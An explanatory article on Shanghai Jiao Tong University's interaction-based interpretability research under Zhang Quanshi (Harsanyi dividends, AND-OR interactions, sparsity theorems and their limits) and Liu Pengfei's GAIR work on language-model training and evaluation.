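# Interaction-based interpretability and alignment research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

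## What are the two research programs, and who runs them?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network gives the output it gives. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) has a group at work in each field. Zhang Quanshi leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, which explains a network's output as a sum of effects, each belonging to a set of words or image regions. Liu Pengfei leads the Generative AI Research lab, GAIR for short, which studies how to train language models to follow instructions, reason and admit ignorance, and how to grade what they write. (Their English-language papers put the surname last: Quanshi Zhang, Pengfei Liu.)

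These are separate groups with different people, methods and aims. Liu is not listed as a member of Zhang's lab or as a co-author on any paper in its long publication list. Zhang's lab studies whether the combinations of inputs that drive a trained network's output can be written down completely and briefly. GAIR starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and studies what further data and feedback will make it useful and honest, and how to measure the improvement.

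### Output scores and the problem of credit

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input into numbers. An image classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A language model does the same, except that its classes are tokens, the words or word fragments that could come next in a text. It writes an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text.

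Anyone who wants to explain an output needs a single number to explain. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, use either the logit of the class in question or its log odds. If the network gives the class a probability p, then

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A probability of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Below 0.5 the log odds are negative. Once a probability is close to 1, further evidence barely changes it, but log odds have no upper limit, which suits a method that adds effects together. The log odds determine how confident the network is, but a single logit does not, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

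Attribution means assigning credit for such a score to the parts of the input. The familiar result is a heatmap, with the influential pixels or words in a strong colour. A crude way to make one for text is to delete each word in turn and record how far the score falls. This fails when words affect the score jointly. Suppose a network that rates film reviews gives "not bad" a favourable score. Neither word is favourable by itself, so dividing the credit between them requires a rule for splitting their joint effect.

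The Shapley value is a well-known rule of this kind from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with players who can pool their efforts. Suppose a pianist playing alone would earn 100 euros and a singer alone 50, while the two together earn 210. If the pianist arrives first, she brings in 100 and the singer adds 110. If the singer arrives first, he brings in 50 and the pianist adds 160. Averaging over the two orders gives the pianist 130 and the singer 80. With more players, each player's Shapley value is still the average of what that player adds on arriving, taken over every possible order of arrival.

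Four conditions, or axioms, single out this division, and no other rule meets all of them:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: players who contribute alike receive alike.
- Nullity: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

To apply the rule to a network, researchers treat the words or image regions as players and the output score as the payoff. The axioms guarantee a fair split of whatever payoffs the researcher supplies, but they don't determine what the network's score would be with some of the words absent. Because a network has no natural way to process a sentence with a missing word, the researcher has to choose a stand-in for it, and a poor choice spoils the result even if the split is fair.

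The two musicians earn 60 euros more together than they do separately. The Shapley value adds 30 euros to each musician's share, so the shares alone don't show that this money came from working together. An interaction, the quantity on which Zhang's lab has built its work, assigns the 60 euros to the pair.

### Zhang Quanshi: from object parts to games

Before he turned to game theory, Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in machine intelligence from Peking University in 2009, then a master's (2011) and a doctorate (2014) from the University of Tokyo under Ryosuke Shibasaki, according to the biography on his lab's page. His papers from those years cover laser-based pedestrian tracking, how people move after disasters, and mining object models from cluttered images with very little labelling. In 2014 he became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Song-Chun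 Zhu, a computer-vision researcher. They worked on And-Or graphs, which describe an object by parts that must occur together and parts that can replace one another. The lab's 2026 model of a network's output also uses the terms AND and OR, but for numerical effects of input words and regions.

The work with Zhu's group moved on to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images with filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. A single filter often responds to several unrelated things, such as a horse's head in one picture and something with no obvious name in another. Zhang, Ying Nian Wu and Zhu addressed this in two ways in 2018. Their "interpretable CNN" adds a term to the training objective that pushes each filter to respond to only one object part, without using part labels. Their "explanatory graph" sorts each filter's responses in a trained network into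 separate part patterns, without changing the network. These patterns are the graph's nodes, and its edges record which patterns activate together and their relative positions.

In *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, the slides of a January 2019 talk, Zhang reported that graphs of this kind cut the error in locating object parts by between a third and two thirds when the system had only three labelled examples. He also objected that the visualization methods then popular show only the salient information in a network, while the real problem is to explain most of it, say 70 to 90 percent. He thought that an accurate explanation of all of it would never come.

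The lab turned to game theory soon afterwards. A *Technical Note* (October 2020) covers game-theoretic interactions of different orders, and in 2021 the lab had papers at major conferences on Shapley-based interactions in language networks, on dropout (a training technique that switches off random units) and on adversarial attacks. By November 2021 the program had its present shape. Its two goals in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) are to extract explicit, countable concepts from what a network has learned and to use those concepts to explain what the network can and cannot represent. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) adds a third goal, to find the mechanism that different explanation methods share.

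The thing to be explained changed along with the tools. The early work was an attempt to interpret single filters inside the network, while the later work treats the network as a whole and explains its output. This helps explain how Zhang, who ruled out a full explanation in 2019, could seven years later co-author a paper concluding that sparse symbolic patterns can explain a network's inference logic "exhaustively and concisely". The claim of exhaustiveness covers the output scores on one input and on masked copies of it, not the inner features about which Zhang was pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's neurons and internal circuits, because the entire network encodes an interaction and no particular neuron can be singled out.

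### What Zhang counts as an explanation

Zhang sets out his standard in an essay on his lab's page. The essay starts from the fact that nobody has the correct explanation of a network, so nobody can judge whether a proposed one is right. Researchers had responded by inventing many methods, each with its own intuition and justification. Zhang argues that if all of them are self-justified and none can verify another, none deserves full trust. He predicts that interpretability research will sooner or later disappear if no theory secures its rigor, and describes himself as "semi-confident" about its future.

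He instead asks that an explanation model its target directly, give numbers, and be tested for objectivity, since looking plausible is not enough. It should also be unique, which means first stating the conditions a good explanation must meet and then showing that only one candidate meets them. His example is the Shapley value. Where no direct check exists, different methods should confirm each other. The theory should also be of some use in designing or training networks.

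An early example is a project by two of Zhang's students, Wang Xin and Ren Jie, on adversarial examples. These are images with a perturbation too small to notice that makes a network misclassify them, and some also fool networks other than the one they were made for. By 2021 researchers had several tricks for making attacks transfer between networks, but little idea why they worked. Wang and Ren measured the interactions between pairs of units in the perturbation, meaning how much more one unit matters when the other is present. In experiments with two families of image networks, attacks with weaker interactions transferred better. The students then argued mathematically that three of the known tricks reduce these interactions, and found by experiment that two more do so. They also built an attack that penalizes the interactions directly, and reported that it improved transfer by 8.2 to 35.4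 percent over the baseline methods.

The last step provides the strongest evidence because it changes the supposed cause and observes the effect, while the earlier steps rely on correlation or on showing that known methods share a property. Even so, the students wrote that their investigation was not very rigorous and that they could not be sure they had found the true nature of transferability. Mutual verification is also open to a more general doubt as a standard, because methods that all start from the Shapley value may agree because they share that starting point. Their agreement is then weak evidence for anyone who doubts the Shapley value itself. Evidence from an independent method, or from a successful intervention like this one, is stronger.

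Zhang remains an associate professor at SJTU. Older university pages, including the John Hopcroft Center's *Quanshi Zhang*, list him at that computer science center, while the August 2026 paper lists his address as the School of Computer Science. His research has moved towards large language models, as has the field. The projects on his SJTU faculty page include one on managing the risks of large models and another, with China Telecom's Shanghai branch, on a prototype system for evaluating how interpretable such models are.

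### How a language model gets its training

GAIR studies the stages by which developers turn raw text into an assistant. In pretraining, the model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning without being explicitly taught them, to the extent that they help it predict. Liu calls generative pretraining the core technical basis of the field in *CS2916 大语言模型*, the slides for his SJTU course on large language models.

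A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by applying the same next-token training to a much smaller set of example prompts with good answers. The model learns to respond like the examples.

In reinforcement learning from feedback, the language model writes its own answers instead of imitating a reference answer. Each answer is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The scores may come from people who compare pairs of answers, a second model fitted to such comparisons, a language model that acts as judge or, in mathematics, a program that checks the final result. The method's weakness is that it rewards whatever the scorer favors, which may include a confident tone or length.

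Each stage leaves a practical question open. How many examples does SFT need if the model has already learned most of its abilities in pretraining? How would a model learn to say that it does not know if the example answers are always confident? Who checks the scorer? Much of GAIR's alignment work addresses these questions, including the small datasets behind its "less is more" papers.

### Liu Pengfei, GAIR and the Shanghai Innovation Institute

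Liu worked on evaluating language systems before he turned to alignment. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Pengfei Liu 0003*, lists Fudan University in Shanghai and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as his former affiliations. According to an older biography, Underline's *Pengfei Liu*, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, where he also co-taught the natural language processing course. His GitHub includes tools from that period, before his Shanghai lab, such as ExplainaBoard, which breaks down where a system does well or badly, and BARTScore, which uses one text-generating model to help grade another's output.

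He is now an associate professor at SJTU, and his university page, *Pengfei Liu*, gives his subject as pretraining, generation and evaluation of natural language. GAIR's project list for 2023 and 2024 shows how the interest in evaluation spread. It opens in September 2023 with Abel, a family of models for mathematics. *Alignment for Honesty* and MathPile, a large collection of mathematical text for pretraining, followed in December. The 2024 entries include a method for rewriting training answers into a better format, a way of grading mathematical reasoning by more than its final answer, and a study of whether a weaker model can help a stronger one reason.

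GAIR's GitHub page describes the lab as "part of SII", with "joint effort from SJTU". SII is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which China's Ministry of Education and the city of Shanghai set up in 2024. Zhuang describes it in *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs* as an experiment in doctoral training. The institute selects students together with 31 universities and lets them change supervisor and topic. In its first year, it admitted about 800 of more than 3,300 applicants. Graduates receive a degree from their home university and a certificate from the institute. A lab can therefore belong to SII and still have SJTU staff and students, and SII news items from March 2026 credit work to a joint SII and SJTU GAIR team.

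The same news items show that alignment is now only one part of the work of Liu's team. That month, the team announced about 45,000 open-source practice environments for training software-engineering agents, a method by which AI develops its own rules for cleaning training data, and a model, developed with the company Sand.ai, that generates video with sound. *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations* (Zheng, 2025) reported that Liu's team presented an automated research system at the institute's first anniversary in September 2025. The team credited the system with finding more than 100 new network architectures in two days. Zhang's lab has kept a narrower focus, with interactions at the centre of its theory since about 2020.

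The two subjects overlap in one area, supervised fine-tuning. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses interactions to examine what fine-tuning changes in a language model's input-output behaviour. GAIR's alignment work with small datasets had raised a similar question.

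## How does an interaction explain one output of a network?

Zhang's lab computes a surplus like the musicians' 60 euros for groups of any number of input variables. An input variable is a unit of the input that a researcher can mask, such as a word, phrase or image region. To mask a word, the researcher replaces the numbers that represent it inside the network with a baseline value meant to carry no information.

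A sentence of n words has 2^n masked states, because each word is either masked or left in place. These include the complete sentence and the one with every word masked. The score to be explained, v, is usually the log odds of the network's answer. For any set of words T, u(T) is the amount those words together add to the score, calculated as v with only the words in T left in place minus v with every word masked.

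### The Harsanyi dividend

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the lab's basic measure in a 1963 paper on bargaining among many players. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the effect of a set of words S as its Harsanyi dividend:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Here |S| is the number of words in S, which is also the order of the interaction. A term has a plus sign if S and T differ by an even number of words, and a minus sign if they differ by an odd number. For a single word, the dividend is just u(a). For a pair it is u(ab) − u(a) − u(b), which for the musicians is 210 − 100 − 50 = 60. For three words it is

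I(abc) = u(abc) − u(ab) − u(ac) − u(bc) + u(a) + u(b) + u(c).

The formula adds the single-word terms back because subtracting the three pairs removes each word's own effect twice, while u(abc) contains it only once.

It is easier to do the calculation from the bottom up. The dividend of a set is its u minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Here is an invented example with three words:

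| Words left in place | u | Dividend of this set |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1.3 | 1.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.0 |
| a, c | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 − 0 = 0 |
| b, c | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 − 0 = 0 |
| a, b, c | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.2 |

The seven dividends add up to 1.5, the u of the full sentence. Two thirds of this comes from a and b jointly. The word c has no effect alone or with only one of the other words, but it raises the joint effect of a and b from 1.0 to 1.2, and this increase of 0.2 is the dividend of all three words. Similarly, with c masked, adding a raises the score by 0.2 if b is masked and by 1.2 if b is present, and the difference of 1.0 is the dividend of the pair.

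The score of a masked sentence is the sum of the dividends of every set whose words are all still in place. The lab's slides for *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* illustrate this with the sentence "I think he is a green hand", where a green hand is a beginner. They list six groups of words. Masking "green" removes the dividends of "green hand", "is green" and "a green hand", so the score is the sum of the dividends of "I think", "I think he" and "he is". The lab calls this an AND interaction because masking any one word in a set removes the set's effect.

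Dividends can be negative. Ren and colleagues give examples from a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, with the parts of a motorbike as input variables. The light and the front wheel together usually raised the score. The front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually had a negative joint effect, so the three together added less to the score than the sum of their effects alone and in pairs.

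If v is smooth, it can be expanded as a Taylor series around the baseline values. Ren and colleagues prove that I(S) is then the sum of all terms that contain every variable in S and no others. A linear function therefore has no interactions of order two or higher, so any such interactions in a network come from its nonlinearity.

### Why the effects always add up

The property that the lab calls universal matching says that, for every set of words S left in place,

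score with S in place = score with everything masked + the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S.

In the example, masking c leaves the dividends of a, b and the pair, which add up to the correct value, 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.3. Masking b instead leaves only the 0.2 for a, which is also correct.

The proof is a matter of counting. Put the definition of the dividend into the sum and ask how often u(L) occurs for some particular subset L of S. It occurs once in the dividend of every set T that contains L and lies within S, with a plus or minus sign according to how many extra words T has. If S has d more words than L, there are "d choose m" sets T with m extra words. The total coefficient of u(L) is therefore

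Σ (d choose m) · (−1)^m, for m from 0 to d, which equals (1 − 1)^d.

This is zero whenever d is greater than zero. Every term cancels except the one with d = 0, where L is S itself, leaving u(S).

No other set of AND effects has this property. The effect of each single word has to equal its u to match the states with one word in place. That fixes the effects of the pairs, which fix those of the trios, and so on up to the full sentence. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use this uniqueness to justify the Harsanyi dividend as the measure of an AND relationship. The dividend meets the standard of uniqueness that Zhang set in his essay.

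### From interactions to Shapley values

A dividend can be treated as a small game that has value I(S) if all members of S are present and zero otherwise. Members of S are interchangeable in this game, so the Shapley axioms give them equal shares and give words outside S nothing. By linearity, a word's shares from all the small games add up to its Shapley value. This value is therefore the sum, over every set that contains the word, of the set's dividend divided by its number of members.

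In the example:

- a receives 0.2 + 1.0/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.77
- b receives 0.1 + 1.0/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.67
- c receives 0 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07

Averaging over the six orders of arrival gives the same numbers. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025), a paper from outside the lab, derives the same rule from the players' marginal contributions.

As with the musicians, the shares alone don't show the joint effects. In a second network, the three words could contribute 0.77, 0.67 and 0.07 with no interactions. Its Shapley values, and any heatmap of them, would be identical to the first network's. But if b is masked, the second network's score is still about 0.83 above the blank input, while the first network's is only 0.2 above it. *Learning to Understand* (2024) makes the same comparison using the mathematical name for the dividend's formula, the Möbius transform, and finds it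 a more powerful and nuanced explanation than the Shapley value.

### Why the lab added OR interactions

AND effects can match any pattern of scores, but some simple patterns require many of them. Li and Zhang's example is the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Suppose either adjective is enough for a network to classify the review as negative, and the second adds nothing. Then u is 1 for "boring", for "disappointing" and for both together, so the dividends are 1, 1 and −1. The −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice and doesn't mean the two words work against each other.

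The number of corrections grows quickly with the number of words. If any one of ten words is enough to produce the output, all 1,023 non-empty sets of those words have a dividend of 1 or −1. Ren and colleagues mention a network that recognizes the sky from any of several blue patches, a simple rule that takes many AND interactions to express.

An OR interaction describes such a case with one number. Its effect is present if at least one member of the set is in place and disappears only when all of them are masked. The formula is the dividend's mirror image, with N standing for the set of all input variables:

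I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(everything in N except T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The OR effect measures how the output changes as words are removed from the full sentence, while the dividend measures how it changes as words are added to a blank one. Removing only "boring" or only "disappointing" does not lower the output. Removing both lowers it by 1, so the pair has an OR effect of 1 and each single word has an OR effect of 0. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

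OR effects alone can also match every masked state, but they need extra terms to describe AND patterns, just as AND effects do for OR patterns. If a score of 1 needs both words, an OR-only description again takes three effects, with 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. The lab's AND-OR logical model therefore uses both kinds. It gives the score of a masked state as a constant, plus the AND effects whose members are all unmasked, plus the OR effects with at least one unmasked member.

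When the score is a log odds, adding an effect to it multiplies the odds of the answer. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, found an AND interaction between "strong" and "spatial" that adds 0.87 to a language model's score for "variation" as the next word, which multiplies the odds of that word by about 2.4. In another prompt, an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowers the score for "rules" by 0.53, which cuts the odds by about 40 percent whether one or both words are present.

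### Extracting the interactions step by step

A researcher first chooses the input variables. Zhang and colleagues use only ten, because each additional variable doubles the computation. For a prompt, they pick ten words or phrases by hand. For an image, they divide an early layer of the network into a grid of five by five blocks, take the ten with the strongest average activation, and never mask the others.

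The researcher then runs the network on every masked state and records the score. With ten variables, this takes 1,024 runs. For an answer of several tokens, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* adds up the log odds of each token given the ones before it.

Next comes the split between AND and OR. For each masked state T, the procedure divides the recorded score into two parts:

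AND part = 0.5 · v(T) + γ(T)

OR part = 0.5 · v(T) − γ(T)

Each masked state has one adjustable number γ, so there are 1,024 of them here. The AND formula applied to the first part gives the AND effects, and the OR formula applied to the second gives the OR effects. The two parts always add up to the recorded score, so universal matching holds for any choice of γ, as Chen and colleagues prove. The score of the fully masked input must also be assigned, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) puts it in the AND part.

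An optimizer then adjusts the γ terms to make the sum of the absolute values of all effects as small as possible. LASSO, a standard statistical method, uses the same idea to get a short list of non-zero coefficients. In the example with two adjectives, setting every γ to zero gives half of the score to each part. The AND effects are then 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the OR effect is 0.5, so their absolute values sum to 2. Moving the whole score into the AND part raises the sum to 3, while moving it into the OR part lowers the sum to its minimum of 1 and leaves only the OR effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same split and objective that Li and Zhang described in 2023.

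The last step is to remove noise, which the formulas amplify. Computing the dividend of a ten-word set involves adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If each score has a small independent random error, the standard deviation of the error in the dividend is 32 times as large. Li and Zhang therefore let the optimizer shift each recorded score slightly if this shortens the list. They suggest limiting each shift to 5 percent of the difference between the scores of the full and the fully masked input. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 version requires the model to match every masked state to within 2 percent of the average such difference.

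Most of the resulting effects are close to zero. Researchers keep the salient ones, those above a threshold, and treat the rest as noise. The threshold is a convention and varies from paper to paper. Ren and colleagues set it at 5 percent of the strongest effect for an input, while Chen and colleagues, in one experiment, kept the 100 strongest effects of each type.

### One output can have several explanations

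The list of interactions is unique if it contains only AND effects. It is no longer unique when the output is split into an AND part and an OR part, because each choice of γ produces a different list and all of the lists match the network. The lab uses the minimization to choose one, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most faithful.

Chen and colleagues tested the extraction on BERT, an older language model, using one sentence from a set of film reviews. They ran it twice with different starting values for γ, and the two lists of strongest interactions overlapped by only 21 percent. They attribute the difference to local minima with similar totals. But the effects depend linearly on the γ terms, so the objective is convex and every local minimum is also a global minimum. Either the optimizer stopped early or several lists are tied for the lowest total.

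Exact ties between lists are easy to construct. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score independently. One list contains a single-word effect of 1 for each word. Another contains an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1, both for the pair. The second list gives 1 when either word is present alone, from the OR effect, and 2 when both are present. Both lists therefore match all four masked states, and each has two entries that total 2. Yet the first list has no interaction between the words, while the second has two. Minimizing the total doesn't favor either list, so a pair of words on an extracted list is not sufficient evidence that the network combines them.

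Chen and colleagues responded by analyzing several networks trained for the same task and favouring the interactions they share. This narrows the choice, and a pattern found in more than one network arguably deserves more trust. But some of the agreement between the networks then comes from the selection, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between lists extracted separately.

### What universal matching proves by itself

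The proof of universal matching uses no facts about neural networks, only a number for each masked state. The result therefore holds for an untrained network, and even for a table of 1,024 random numbers. Mathematicians know it as Möbius inversion, which Gian-Carlo Rota set out in general form in 1964. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) states it for any real-valued function of on-off variables, and *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) applies it to the constraints in an instruction, without masking any words.

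The lab's papers often stress that the interactions reproduce the network's output on an exponential number of masked inputs. The researcher computed the effects from those same outputs, so the match is not a successful prediction. With AND effects alone, the calculation turns 1,024 scores into 1,024 numbers, counting the constant. The match also doesn't show what the network would do with a different sentence.

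*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* went too far in claiming that matching the network's outputs guarantees that the explanation "encodes the same logic" as the network. The example of the two words that each add 1 is a counterexample once OR effects are allowed, because two different logical descriptions fit the same outputs. Chen and colleagues more carefully write that matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that AND-OR interactions are only one possible way to represent what a network does.

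Dividends can add up exactly to a function's score and still explain nothing that a simple rule doesn't explain better. One example is a function that scores 1 if an odd number of words is in place, and 0 otherwise. Each single word has a dividend of 1, each pair −2 and each trio 4. With ten words, none of the 1,023 dividends is zero, and the dividend of the full set is −512, even though the score is always 0 or 1.

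The lab's explanation is useful only if a few interaction effects account for nearly all of the network's output. The lab reports this sparsity in most of the trained networks it has examined, but it is an empirical claim that could be false for a given network.

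## Are the interactions really few, and what does the proof show?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who decide on parole, bail or medical care should use models simple enough to read directly, rather than explain a black box after it is trained. She reasons that no explanation can match a black box perfectly, because one that did would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90 percent of the time, the user can't tell which cases fall in the other 10 percent.

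Even when a simple model closely matches another model's outputs, it may rely on different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't.

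Zhang's lab presents its proof of sparsity partly as an answer to Rudin. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) attributes to her the belief that many features of a black-box model can't be explained as symbolic concepts. (The title of the ICLR 2024 version has "interaction primitives" in place of "symbolic concepts".) But her objection is about fidelity, and a short list of effects can be as unfaithful to the model as a long one.

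The lab's method avoids the COMPAS mistake, because if the network ignores a word, every dividend that includes the word is zero. But the list of interactions covers only one input and its masked copies, so it can't replace the network. The theorem concerns only the conditions under which that list is short.

### Three assumptions and a bound

Let ū(m) be the average of u over all masked states that leave m of the n words in place. Ren and colleagues assume that:

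- no interaction involves more than M words, with M much smaller than n;
- ū(m) never falls as m rises, so on average the network doesn't lose confidence when less is masked;
- confidence doesn't collapse under masking, meaning that ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m, for some constant p.

A network given half of the words must on average keep at least half of its score if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2.

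A random state with m words in place contains any given set of k words with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k). By universal matching, the score of the state is the sum of the dividends inside it. Therefore

ū(m) = Σ [(m choose k) / (n choose k)] · A(k), for k from 1 to M,

where A(k) is the sum of all effects of order k. Ren and colleagues give an example with five variables and the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃, where a variable is 1 if it is in place and 0 if it is masked. This function has two effects of order one, two of order two and one of order three, each equal to 1. With two variables in place, the average score is 1.0. With three, it is 2 · 3/5 + 2 · 3/10 + 1/10 = 1.9. (The paper gives 1.8 because it lists one of the ten states as 0 instead of 1.) The average rises even though x₄ and x₅ do nothing, so the second assumption allows for some irrelevant words.

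The second and third assumptions together keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p · ū(1). The averages are weighted sums of the totals A(k), so bounds on the averages also bound the totals. Ren and colleagues show that each total grows with n no faster than about n^(p+δ). The correction δ depends on how much the totals of different orders offset each other, and the theorem gives no fixed upper bound on it.

The last step goes from totals to counts. Let τ be the threshold for a salient interaction, and let η be the sum of the effects of one order divided by the sum of their absolute values. Each salient interaction uses up at least τ of the absolute sum, so

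number of salient interactions of order k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η|).

If the effects of some order add up to 2 and η is 0.5, their absolute values add up to 4. With a threshold of 0.1, at most 40 of them can be salient.

The proof's weak point is that positive and negative effects of the same order can cancel in the averages, and the second and third assumptions restrict only the averages. In an invented table of scores for ten words, each single word has an effect of 0.1. Of the 912 sets of three to seven words, half of each size have an effect of 0.1 and the other half −0.1. The effects for each of these sizes sum to zero, so ū(m) is m/10, which satisfies both assumptions with p equal to 1. Yet the table has 922 effects of equal strength. It strains only the first assumption, since M is 7 out of 10. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much higher when effects nearly cancel,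 but they don't prove that this doesn't happen in trained networks.

The first assumption also limits the number of possible interactions more than the other two do. With 100 words and M equal to 3, there are 166,750 possible interactions, compared with about 10^30 if every order is allowed. Ren and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an interaction among, say, 100 variables would require a very elaborate mechanism, because it would vanish if any one of them were masked. They also found that the average strength of high-order interactions in language models was usually close to zero.

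### The test on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, language models that are small by current standards. They took the first 1,000 passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had each model predict the next word after an opening of at least 30 words. They used ten meaningful words in each opening as input variables. On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient, while the theorem's bound was roughly 180 to 290. In 84.5 to 89.9 percent of samples, the average score rose steadily as fewer words were masked, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining samples.

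The count is more convincing than one from the full extraction procedure, because it includes only AND effects. The optimizer could shift each score by up to 4 percent to remove noise, but it couldn't shorten the list by dividing the score between AND and OR effects. However, the researchers left out sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the", and sentences where masking all ten words changed the score by less than a set amount. The result therefore applies to predictions that clearly depend on the chosen words.

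The comparison with the bound adds almost nothing. Since η is calculated from the same effects, |A(k)|/|η| is the sum of their absolute values, and the formula divides that sum by the threshold. For any table of numbers, the number of effects above the threshold can't exceed the result, whether or not the three assumptions hold. Calculating η also requires extracting all the interactions, so the bound doesn't save that work.

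Ren and colleagues treat the effects below the threshold as zeros. They argue that hundreds of added and subtracted scores would nearly cancel only if the network were improbably well tuned. But smooth functions produce tiny remainders without tuning. Suppose the score starts at 1 and each of ten words multiplies it by 1.1 when in place. The dividend of a single word is then 0.1, that of a pair 0.01 and that of a trio 0.001, so all 1,023 sets have an effect, though most are minute. These small effects aren't noise, even if ignoring them may do little harm to the fit.

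The researchers also list cases where sparsity fails, including random noise in the output, high-order OR relations like the blue patches of sky, and parity, the task of judging whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. For parity, they trained a small network on 1,000 sequences of ten binary digits until it classified all of them correctly, then measured values of p from 9.9 to 19.7. For ten variables, n^p is about 32 when p is 1.5 but about 8 billion when p is 9.9, so the theorem no longer limits the number of interactions. This result supports the theory better than the comparison with the bound does, because the third assumption fails on a task known to have dense interactions. Ren and colleagues consider parity untypical of classification because no particular combination of digits indicates the answer.

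### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues dropped the limit on high orders in August 2026 and now use two criteria. The first is again that the average score rises as fewer variables are masked. The second is smoothness, which means that the gain from unmasking one more variable doesn't change abruptly. If v̄(k) is the average score with k variables in place, then

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n, for some constant C.

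The new bound on the number of salient interactions is L/(η · ε), where ε is the threshold and L is the smallest sum of the absolute values of the order totals that reproduces the average scores to within ε. Zhang and colleagues estimated L by simulation instead of deriving a general limit for it. For each choice of n, C and ε, they generated 10,000 random sequences of average scores that meet both criteria and calculated the 95th percentile of L. The result therefore covers 95% of the sampled sequences, rather than all possible ones.

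They also measured η rather than deriving it. In language models it averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 for 96.6 percent of samples, and in image networks it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for 86.9 percent. These figures suggest that cancellation is moderate in practice. But in the paper's abstract, they claim to prove that the two criteria lead to sparse interactions. The invented table with 922 equal effects meets both criteria, because its averages lie on a straight line, so the proof needs limited cancellation as a third condition.

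The measurements cover far more networks than those in 2023. Zhang and colleagues used 100 sentences for language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1,000 photographs for image classifiers, and 100 three-dimensional motorbike shapes for the classifier PointNet. With ten input variables, there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. The average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models, and larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer.

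The researchers then kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input, added a constant, and compared the result with the network's score on every masked state. R², the share of the variation in the scores that this approximation accounted for, was 0.997, so the typical error was about 5 percent of the scores' standard deviation.

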